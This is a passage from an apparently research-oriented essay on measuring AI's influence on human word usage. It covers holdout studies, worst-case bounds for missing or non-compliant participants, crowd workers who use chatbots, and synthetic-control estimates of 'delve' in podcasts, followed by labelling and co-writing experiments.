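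Selection may have distorted this experiment too. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with weak skills could pass by using the AI. In all, the exclusions removed 43 people from the control group and only six from the AI group. When the researchers tested everyone's skills before the AI was available, they excluded similar shares of both groups. The rates of skipped problems were then closer, at 10% and 7%, and the difference was not statistically significant, though the AI group still solved fewer problems. Skipping a fraction problem is also a much smaller matter than refusing to join a study.

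Still, Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) shows that the share of users has risen from a third in 2024, so a company that waits will find fewer people with no AI habits to give up. Waiting can also distort comparisons over time. Suppose 90% of people would agree to be holdouts this year, scoring 0.60, but only the most cautious 40% would agree in three years, scoring 0.68. The estimate of usage without AI would rise by 0.08 even if nobody had changed how they use the word.

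### How wrong could the estimate be?

Suppose 30% of a holdout is unobserved, and the other 70% call an average of 60% of the test cases harmful. The unobserved people might call none of the cases harmful, or all of them, so the true rate for the whole group is at least 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42 and at most 0.42 + 0.30 = 0.72.

In general, if a share $m$ is unobserved and the rest average $p$, the true rate $\theta$ satisfies

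$$(1-m)\,p \;\le\; \theta \;\le\; (1-m)\,p + m.$$

| Share unobserved | Lowest possible rate | Highest possible rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| 30% | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.84 |

These worst-case bounds require no assumption about why people are missing. The distance between them always equals the share of people unobserved, so a larger holdout with the same refusal rate does not narrow them. If 30% are unobserved and the assistant's users score 0.50, the assistant may have done anything from lowering usage by 22 points to raising it by 8.

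People who refuse to give up AI count as unobserved even if they answer the survey, because their answers show only how they use the word with AI.

If researchers are confident that the missing 30% differ from the others by at most 20 points, they can narrow the range to between 0.54 and 0.66. They could also offer a random sample of the missing people much more money to take part. If half of the sample accept and score 0.50, the range without that assumption shrinks to between 0.495 and 0.645. The larger offer works best before the study begins, while those people have no history with the assistant.

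### Holdouts who use AI secretly

When someone refuses to work without AI, researchers at least know whose answers are missing, but they can't tell from a holdout's answers whether that person secretly used the assistant. In the first METR study, screen recordings showed AI use in 3 of 54 tasks where developers were not supposed to use it, at least once apparently by accident, but researchers could not record everything a holdout does for two years.

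Secret use also widens the bounds twice as much as refusal does. Suppose all 1,000 holdouts answer and average 0.60, but 10% of them secretly used the assistant. The researchers don't know what those 100 people answered or what they would have answered without it. At one extreme, the 100 called everything harmful but would have called nothing harmful without AI, so the true rate is 0.50. At the other extreme it is 0.70, which makes the range 20 points wide. If the 100 had admitted using AI, the researchers could have removed their answers, and the range would have been ten points wide. Holdouts should therefore be able to admit AI use without losing their pay.

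### Paid workers who ask a chatbot

Designers often pay online workers to judge whether something is harmful, and those workers may pass the question to a chatbot. Surveys disagree about how common this is. Janet Xu, Simone Zhang and AJ Alvero surveyed about 800 users of Prolific, a platform that supplies paid research participants. Nearly a third said they had used AI to answer survey questions, TechRound reports. They most often wanted help expressing their thoughts, according to *AI in Surveys*. Such help is a problem in a study of word choice.

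*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Guntuku, 2026) compared workers' reports of AI use with records of AI use. Only one in eight of the 2,500 workers surveyed admitted ever using AI on a study. The researchers also matched 712,930 submissions with ChatGPT histories that weekly users had donated. Of these users, 68% had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but in only 1% of submissions, and that share had not detectably increased in more than three years.

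If a chatbot writes 1% of answers, an average usage rate can be off by at most one percentage point. The true share could be higher, because workers who rely heavily on AI may be less willing to donate their histories, and a ChatGPT history doesn't show use of other chatbots. The risk is also greater for a small panel. In Guntuku's data, 5% of workers accounted for 64% of the AI-assisted submissions. One such person among 20 annotators would supply 5% of the verdicts.

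Platforms currently do little to prevent this. Workers who used AI almost always got paid, even when the instructions prohibited AI. Half of the assisted submissions were choices from fixed answers, such as "harmful" or "not harmful", which the platform's AI detector does not check. Prolific's own study found little chatbot infiltration of its surveys. But in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), the political scientist Sean Westwood objects that the company has a financial interest in that result and has not let outside researchers test its detector.

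The larger problem is that everyone whose submissions Guntuku observed used ChatGPT every week. That history influences even the answers they write without help, so catching every cheater would bring the designer no closer to identifying usage uninfluenced by AI.

### Comparing people by the group they were assigned to

When some people ignore their assignment, the standard approach is an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares everyone assigned to one group with everyone assigned to the other, whatever they did. This correctly estimates the effect of the assignment, provided that nearly everyone answers the survey. Moving holdouts who used AI into the user group would undo the randomization, because people chose for themselves whether to comply.

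The effect of an assignment can be much smaller than the effect of using AI. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a trial that randomly gave access to Claude Code, a coding agent, to 400 social scientists who had not used such agents before. Of those with access, 34% used AI to clean data, compared with 25% of the control group. Access therefore changed this behavior for only about nine people in 100.

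If the same thing happened in a study of word usage, and using AI lowered a person's usage rate by 20 points, the two groups would differ by only 1.8 points. Researchers can recover the 20 by dividing 1.8 by 0.09, if the assignment affects word usage only by changing whether people use AI, and if nobody uses AI just because they were told not to. But the division magnifies chance errors, so a one-point margin of error becomes about 11 points.

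The 20 points also describe only some of the participants, because the division gives the average effect on compliers, who use the treatment only if assigned to it. Two other types are always-takers, who use it either way, and never-takers, who avoid it either way (Ohnishi and Sabbaghi, 2022, *A Bayesian Analysis of Two-Stage Randomized Experiments in the Presence of Interference*). In the example, always-takers are 25% of the participants, and the study never observes how they would use the word without AI. An estimate of usage without AI for the whole group therefore still needs worst-case bounds, with $m = 0.25$.

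A person's type can also depend on other people. In their study of two-stage randomized designs, Ohnishi and Sabbaghi let a person's type vary with the share of the group assigned to treatment. Someone might willingly go without an AI assistant while few colleagues have one, but secretly start using one once the whole office has it. Holdouts would then be least reliable in communities where AI is most common.

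### Consent and cost

Ohnishi and Sabbaghi note that it can be unethical to force people to follow their assignment. Holdouts must be free to leave, for example if they fall ill and want the assistant's advice, and those who need it most will probably leave first. The researchers can limit the effect of these departures by surveying everyone at the start and asking anyone who leaves to repeat the survey before using the assistant. People also need to know what they are giving up before they consent, but the researchers can leave out that the study is about the word "harmful", because knowing this might make people think about the word more than usual.

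Consent is harder to get for a town-wide holdout, because the residents are unlikely to all agree. A town council could accept on their behalf, but residents who objected would have good reason to get the assistant some other way.

Fair compensation could be expensive. The median respondent in METR's survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. Paying 1,000 holdouts that share of a $5,000 monthly salary for two years would cost about $35 million. METR considers the figure weak evidence, and most people would probably accept less than technical workers who use AI all day. But the price may rise as AI improves, because METR expects trials to become more expensive as working without AI takes more extra effort. Higher pay also tends to attract people who need the money, so holdouts recruited this way may not represent everyone else.

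Money may not be the main obstacle. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* argues that skilled staff are harder to find than funding, and that long, rigorous studies don't fit companies' release schedules. A company could replace its assistant several times during a two-year holdout, and the result would then reflect the combined influence of several models, some already withdrawn.

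METR suggests taking away people's AI access for one month with some probability, to check whether they value it as much as they claim. Few people would refuse a month, but a month can't undo what they have already learned from AI. A company could instead keep serving the holdouts while having the assistant decline to discuss what is harmful. They would lose much less, so more of them would stay for years. But they would still pick up the assistant's wording from its other answers, and Ana's score in that study would probably fall between 28 and her one-person figure of 34.

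## "Delve" and ChatGPT: estimating usage without a control group

Researchers who study ChatGPT's influence have no holdout group. OpenAI released it to the public on November 30, 2022, and within two months more than 100 million people had used it. Researchers therefore have to estimate from other data how people would talk today without it.

In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024, revised July 2026), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues did this for individual words. Early versions of ChatGPT used some words far more than people do, most famously "delve". When GPT-3.5 edited scientific abstracts, the odds that an abstract contained "delve" rose about 380-fold. The researchers wanted to know whether people then started saying the word more in unscripted conversation, where they can't paste in a chatbot's text. They measured each word's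 frequency as the share of podcast episodes in a month that contain it.

### A stand-in made of other words

Their method is called synthetic control. A well-known earlier application estimated the effect of California's tobacco control program by comparing California with a weighted mix of other states that had followed the same path before the program began. For "delve", other words take the place of the other states:

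1. The researchers pick 100 "donor" words whose frequencies were closest to that of "delve" in the six years before ChatGPT's release.
2. They give each donor a weight so that the weighted average follows "delve" as closely as possible over those six years. No weight can be negative, and the weights add up to one.
3. They keep the same weights after the release. The weighted average then stands in for the path "delve" would have taken without ChatGPT.

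If $y_{j,t}$ is the logarithm of donor $j$'s frequency in month $t$, and $w_j$ is its weight, the estimated effect on "delve" is

$$y_{\text{delve},t} - \sum_j w_j\, y_{j,t}.$$

For science and technology podcasts, the mix is 24% "arc", 20% "dose", 16% "convey", 12% "trauma" and 11% "Mars", with smaller amounts of six other words.

Words with meanings similar to "delve" would be worse substitutes for it, because ChatGPT could change how often people use them too. Suppose "delve" and "explore" each appear in 10% of episodes, and ChatGPT leads speakers to replace "explore" with "delve" in 2% of episodes. "Delve" rises to 12% and "explore" falls to 8%, so comparing them gives a difference of four percentage points, twice the true effect. Yakura and colleagues therefore excluded the 20 words closest in meaning to "delve". They also excluded the half of the vocabulary that ChatGPT overuses or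 underuses most when it edits text.

The method tries to estimate a word's no-AI baseline, specifically how often it would be used in a world without ChatGPT. Since the whole society received the treatment, the estimated effect includes usage people picked up from one another, which a comparison of users with holdouts in the same town would miss.

### What happened in the podcasts

The researchers started with 1.4 million English-language episodes published between January 2017 and April 2026. They kept those where at least two people took turns speaking and a classifier trained on human ratings labeled the speech as spontaneous. That left 824,634 episodes, or 737,083 hours. They transcribed all of them with the same software, because YouTube's own transcripts show a sudden increase in "um" around May 2020 that probably reflects a change in YouTube's software. They also excluded irrelevant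 uses of words, such as mentions of Taylor Swift when counting "swift".

The table shows how far the frequency of "delve" was above or below its synthetic control, with 95% intervals.

| Podcasts | Months 13–18 after release | November 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (+22% to +63%) | −15% (−35% to +8%) |
| Education | +32% (−5% to +75%) | −11% (−40% to +31%) |
| Business | +31% (0% to +67%) | −30% (−50% to +3%) |
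| Sports | −7% (−40% to +41%) | −38% (−68% to +13%) |
| Sample of all categories | +9% (−15% to +32%) | −35% (−57% to −7%) |

The evidence for a rise in the use of "delve" is strong only in science and technology, where speakers probably encounter the most AI-written text. In the sample of all categories, its use may not have risen.

Of the 36 words that ChatGPT most prefers, 28 became more common relative to their synthetic controls and eight became less common. The change was statistically credible for 13 of the 28 and two of the eight. On average, growth in the use of these 36 words sped up by about 7% a year, so "delve" is an extreme case. Words that ChatGPT avoids did not become rarer.

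To see whether chance could explain the result, Yakura and colleagues applied the same procedure to each of the 100 donor words, as if ChatGPT had favored it. None departed from its synthetic control as sharply as "delve" did, relative to how well the control had fitted before the release. They also tested 28 earlier months as if ChatGPT had been released then, and found no acceleration in the use of its preferred words.

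Word frequencies change for many reasons other than ChatGPT's influence. "Pandemic" and "vaccine" became rarer after 2022, while "gpu" and "python" became more common as interest in machine learning grew. A change in one word around the time of ChatGPT's release would therefore be weak evidence of its influence. The better evidence is that the increase is concentrated in the words ChatGPT prefers, most of which have no obvious connection to AI as a topic.

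### Were the donor words untouched?

The estimate depends on three assumptions. The first is that speakers didn't change their usage in anticipation of ChatGPT's release, which is easy to accept. The second is that the donor words resembled "delve" closely enough before the release that they would have continued to resemble it without ChatGPT. The third is that ChatGPT didn't affect the use of the donor words, which Yakura and colleagues acknowledge they can't guarantee.

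The word "dose" is a reason to doubt the second assumption. People presumably said it often while COVID vaccines were in the news and less often afterwards. If its frequency fell by a fifth for that reason, the whole mix would fall by about 4%, and "delve" would seem to rise by 4 or 5% without any influence from ChatGPT. That is far too little to explain the 44% rise. The rise also still appeared after several changes to the method, including using only ten donors and dropping the filters for meaning and for ChatGPT's preferences, although the evidence was weaker in some versions.

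Influence on the donors is harder to rule out. If ChatGPT lowered the frequency of the donor mix by 10%, the true rise in "delve" was 30%, and if it raised the mix by 10%, the true rise was 58%. The filter for ChatGPT's preferences shows only that ChatGPT, when it edits text, uses the donors about as often as people do. ChatGPT could still change how often people say them, for example by leading science podcasts to spend more time on chatbots and less on Mars.

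Yakura and colleagues reply that even if ChatGPT affected the donor words, the difference between its preferred words and neutral words still reflects its preferences. This is a good defence of the claim that ChatGPT influenced speech, but it doesn't help estimate how frequent a word would have been without ChatGPT, because that estimate depends on how the frequencies of the donor words changed over time.

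Economists have ways of dealing with affected donors. Di Stefano and Mellace (2024), in *The inclusive synthetic control method*, re-estimate how reunification affected West Germany's income. Austria is a useful donor, but reunification may have affected it too, so they build a synthetic control for each country. Let $\theta_G$ and $\theta_A$ be the true effects on West Germany and Austria, $w$ Austria's weight in West Germany's mix, and $v$ West Germany's weight in Austria's. The two estimated gaps are then

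$$g_G = \theta_G - w\,\theta_A, \qquad g_A = \theta_A - v\,\theta_G,$$

and solving the two equations gives both effects.

This works if the mixes also contain countries that reunification did not affect. If ChatGPT may have affected every word, there is no unique solution, because the weights in each mix add up to one and so adding the same amount to every word's effect leaves all the gaps unchanged. *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects* (2019) can often handle this case, but only by assuming more about how the effect spreads. *Spillover Detection for Donor Selection in Synthetic Control Models* (2024) instead uses data from before the event to predict each donor's values afterwards, and excludes donors that don't match the prediction. For podcasts, that test might well exclude "dose", but it wouldn't show whether ChatGPT or the end of the pandemic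 had changed the word's usage.

### Why "delve" fell again

The gap between use of "delve" and its synthetic control peaked around the middle of 2024 and then shrank. In the last six months of data, use of "delve" in science and technology podcasts was 15% below its synthetic control. The interval for that figure includes zero, so the safest conclusion is that the earlier rise had disappeared.

Speakers may have started avoiding "delve" once it became known as a sign of AI writing. The models also changed. GPT-4o, which became free to use in May 2024, raised the odds of "delve" in edited abstracts 40-fold instead of 380-fold, and GPT-5 uses it less than people do.

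Studies of written English disagree about whether the decline of words like "delve" is due more to writers avoiding them or to changes in the models. According to *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025), "delve" and "intricate" began to decline in scientific abstracts after March and April 2024, around the time researchers publicly identified them as typical of AI. The decline began slightly before GPT-4o came out, which favors avoidance. *Writing in Symbiosis* (2025) also interprets a reversal in writing style during late 2023 and 2024 as avoidance, although a measure of style can't reveal writers' motives. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of human-computer interaction conference papers, attributes the decline to the models, because only some of the well-known AI words became rarer.

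If people had merely stopped encountering "delve", its frequency in speech should have returned to the synthetic control and stayed there. A fall below the control suggests that people are avoiding the word, unless they are now imitating newer models that rarely use it. However, the fall is clearest in the sample of all categories, where there had been no clear rise. Avoidance could still explain this, since people can avoid a word they never picked up, but a synthetic control may also become less reliable three years after the period it was fitted to.

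Someone who says "explore" instead of "delve" for fear of sounding like a chatbot is also influenced by AI. In science and technology podcasts, the frequency of "delve" must have crossed its estimated no-ChatGPT level as it fell, and a researcher who looked only at the month when it crossed would have found no effect.

### An experiment with two AI vocabularies

The podcast data can't show whether a particular speaker learned "delve" from ChatGPT, so Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment with 496 people, who played 12 rounds of a picture-guessing game with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. In each round, the participant used the chatbot's typed answers to work out which of six pictures they referred to, and then described that picture aloud. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to use only one word, chosen at random, from each of nine pairs of synonyms, such as "cup" and "mug".

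After the game, participants spent three minutes on unrelated puzzles and then described new pictures without the chatbot. The table shows how often they used a word, depending on whether the chatbot had used it.

| Stage | Chatbot had used the word | Chatbot had used its synonym |
|---|---|---|
| During the game | 61% | 17% |
| New pictures, after the puzzles | 58% | 23% |

When participants later had to choose between the two words for each item, they picked the chatbot's word 63% of the time. Only 15 of the 496 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

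Because the synonyms were chosen at random, this is strong evidence that the chatbot's wording influenced people, at least for a few minutes. But every participant talked to the chatbot, so the experiment compares two AI vocabularies and has no group without AI. The results are therefore consistent with different rates of usage without AI. Suppose the percentages for new pictures apply to "mug". If people would have said "mug" 40% of the time without the chatbot, it raised that figure by 18 points in one group and lowered it by 17 in the other. If they would have said it 23% of the time, the chatbot raised the figure by 35 points in one group and had no effect in the other.

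The final choice between synonyms has a benchmark. Each word in a pair was the chatbot's word for about half of the participants who saw that pair, so if the chatbot had no influence, participants would choose its word about 50% of the time on average. But that average doesn't show how often people would have chosen a particular word, such as "mug", on their own.

A control group that described the pictures without using the chatbot would supply the missing figure, but only for the effect of this one conversation. Because 96% of the participants had used chatbots before, even that group's results would have been close to the one-answer baseline.

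### A more cautious reading

In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) studied the same question with much less data and drew a weaker conclusion. They collected 22.1 million words from 17 podcasts, mostly about science and technology, with equal numbers of episodes from before and after 2022. Of 20 words associated with AI, 14 became more common and six became less common. The 20 words rose in frequency by about 23% on average, and their synonyms by a statistically insignificant 3%.

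"Delve" rose by 47%, close to the 44% that Yakura and colleagues found. But the count rose only from about 30 uses to about 50, which is too few to rule out chance. The studies conflict on other words. "Crucial" rose relative to its synthetic control in the larger study, but its frequency fell by a quarter in the smaller one.

Anderson and colleagues write that "there is no counterfactual" and that the words might have spread without AI. Many were already becoming more common in writing before ChatGPT, which may only have amplified the trend. They think a stronger causal claim would require following speakers for years and recording how much AI-generated language each encounters.

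The synthetic control answers part of this objection because it matches each word's earlier path, so a trend that simply continued would not show up as an effect. It can't rule out that a word was about to take off anyway, as "awesome" once did. That could easily happen to one word, but it is much less likely to happen to so many words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, just after its release.

The words might still share a cause that predates ChatGPT, such as a change in taste that affected both podcasters and the people whose feedback trained the model. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) found some evidence that raters' taste matters. Participants preferred abstracts containing more of the words that training on feedback seems to promote, by 52.4% to 47.6%. The study excluded texts with the most notorious AI words. Its participants came mainly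 from Africa, because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. It is not obvious why popular English-language podcasts would have shifted towards these raters' taste just when ChatGPT came out, so ChatGPT's influence is the better explanation for the general pattern, though the size of the effect on any one word remains uncertain.

### Text that no person wrote

Written text would provide far more data than podcasts, but much of it is no longer human usage. The review *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) includes estimates that AI processed at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts in PubMed in 2024, and 6.5% to 16.9% of the text in peer reviews.

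Even a modest share of AI-written documents can distort estimates of how often people use a word. Suppose "delve" appears in 1% of the documents people write themselves and in 20% of those a chatbot writes. If chatbots write a tenth of all documents, the word appears in 2.9% of the total. Its frequency has almost tripled, although nobody has changed how they write. Removing the AI-written documents would solve the problem, but detectors make mistakes, and many documents are partly human and partly AI.

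The problem extends beyond English. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) reports that words overused by AI have become more common in news writing, while comparable words have not. Journalists may have absorbed these words, or they may be publishing text written by chatbots. Speech is better evidence because a person has to say the word, although a podcast host may still read out questions written by a chatbot.

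Text from before the release doesn't have this problem. The wordfreq database, which records word frequencies in several kinds of online sources, stops at 2021. Its creator, Robyn Speer, decided not to update it because generative AI has "polluted the data" and reliable information about how people have used language since then may not exist.

Archives like this are uninfluenced by AI but increasingly out of date. They show how people used "harmful" in 2021 and provide the early data that a synthetic control needs, but they can't show how usage would have changed since then without AI.

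An archive also contains only what people happened to write, so it doesn't show how they would have judged a fixed list of cases. If nobody in 2021 called a certain food additive harmful, people may have thought it was safe, or they may never have considered it. A survey in 2021 could have distinguished these possibilities, but it is now too late to run one.

### How often people say a word and what they apply it to

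Even a perfect estimate of a word's frequency would not give its usage rate. People might say "harmful" in 3% of conversations both before and after an AI's release, but apply it to 40 of 100 test cases before and 28 after. Or a scandal in the news might lead them to say it twice as often while they still apply it to the same cases. The evidence on "delve" shows that AI can change people's vocabulary, but not that it changes which things people call harmful.

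In the picture game, too, participants learned a new label for an object they could already identify. Someone who switches from "cup" to "mug" still refers to the same object.

An experiment on labelling comes closer to measuring application. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara asked online workers to apply a set of labels to 200 quotes from conversations about health and vaccination in New York. One group worked without AI, and others saw labels suggested by a language model. A quote received a label if at least three of five workers applied it. The group without AI applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to four quotes, and a group that saw GPT-4's suggestions applied it to 19.

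The usage rate rose from 2% to 9.5% of the same 200 cases. Schroeder and colleagues point out that the concept the workers apply becomes more like the model's. The group without AI provides a one-answer baseline. However, the other workers could see the suggestions while they answered, so some may have deferred to the model without changing their own understanding of the label. The experiment didn't test how they would label new quotes afterwards without help.

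In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others used an AI assistant that suggested arguments for one side. The assistant affected both what people wrote and how they answered a survey about social media after its help had ended. Judging whether something is good or bad is much closer to judging whether it is "harmful" than a preference for "delve" is.

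In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) used 19 interviews and records of 1,291 writing sessions to investigate how such an effect arises. Writers often read a suggestion before they finished forming their own ideas, and then developed the topic it raised. Topics from the suggestions appeared in the final essays even when the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. Yet the writers felt fully in control. An assistant could similarly change what people call harmful by influencing which consequences they think of.

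People can change their opinion without changing how they use a word. Someone who decides that social media is bad for society may have thought of an effect she had overlooked, while still using "bad" as she did before. To help separate the two kinds of change, researchers could give people with and without the assistant's help the same facts about a case before asking whether it is harmful.
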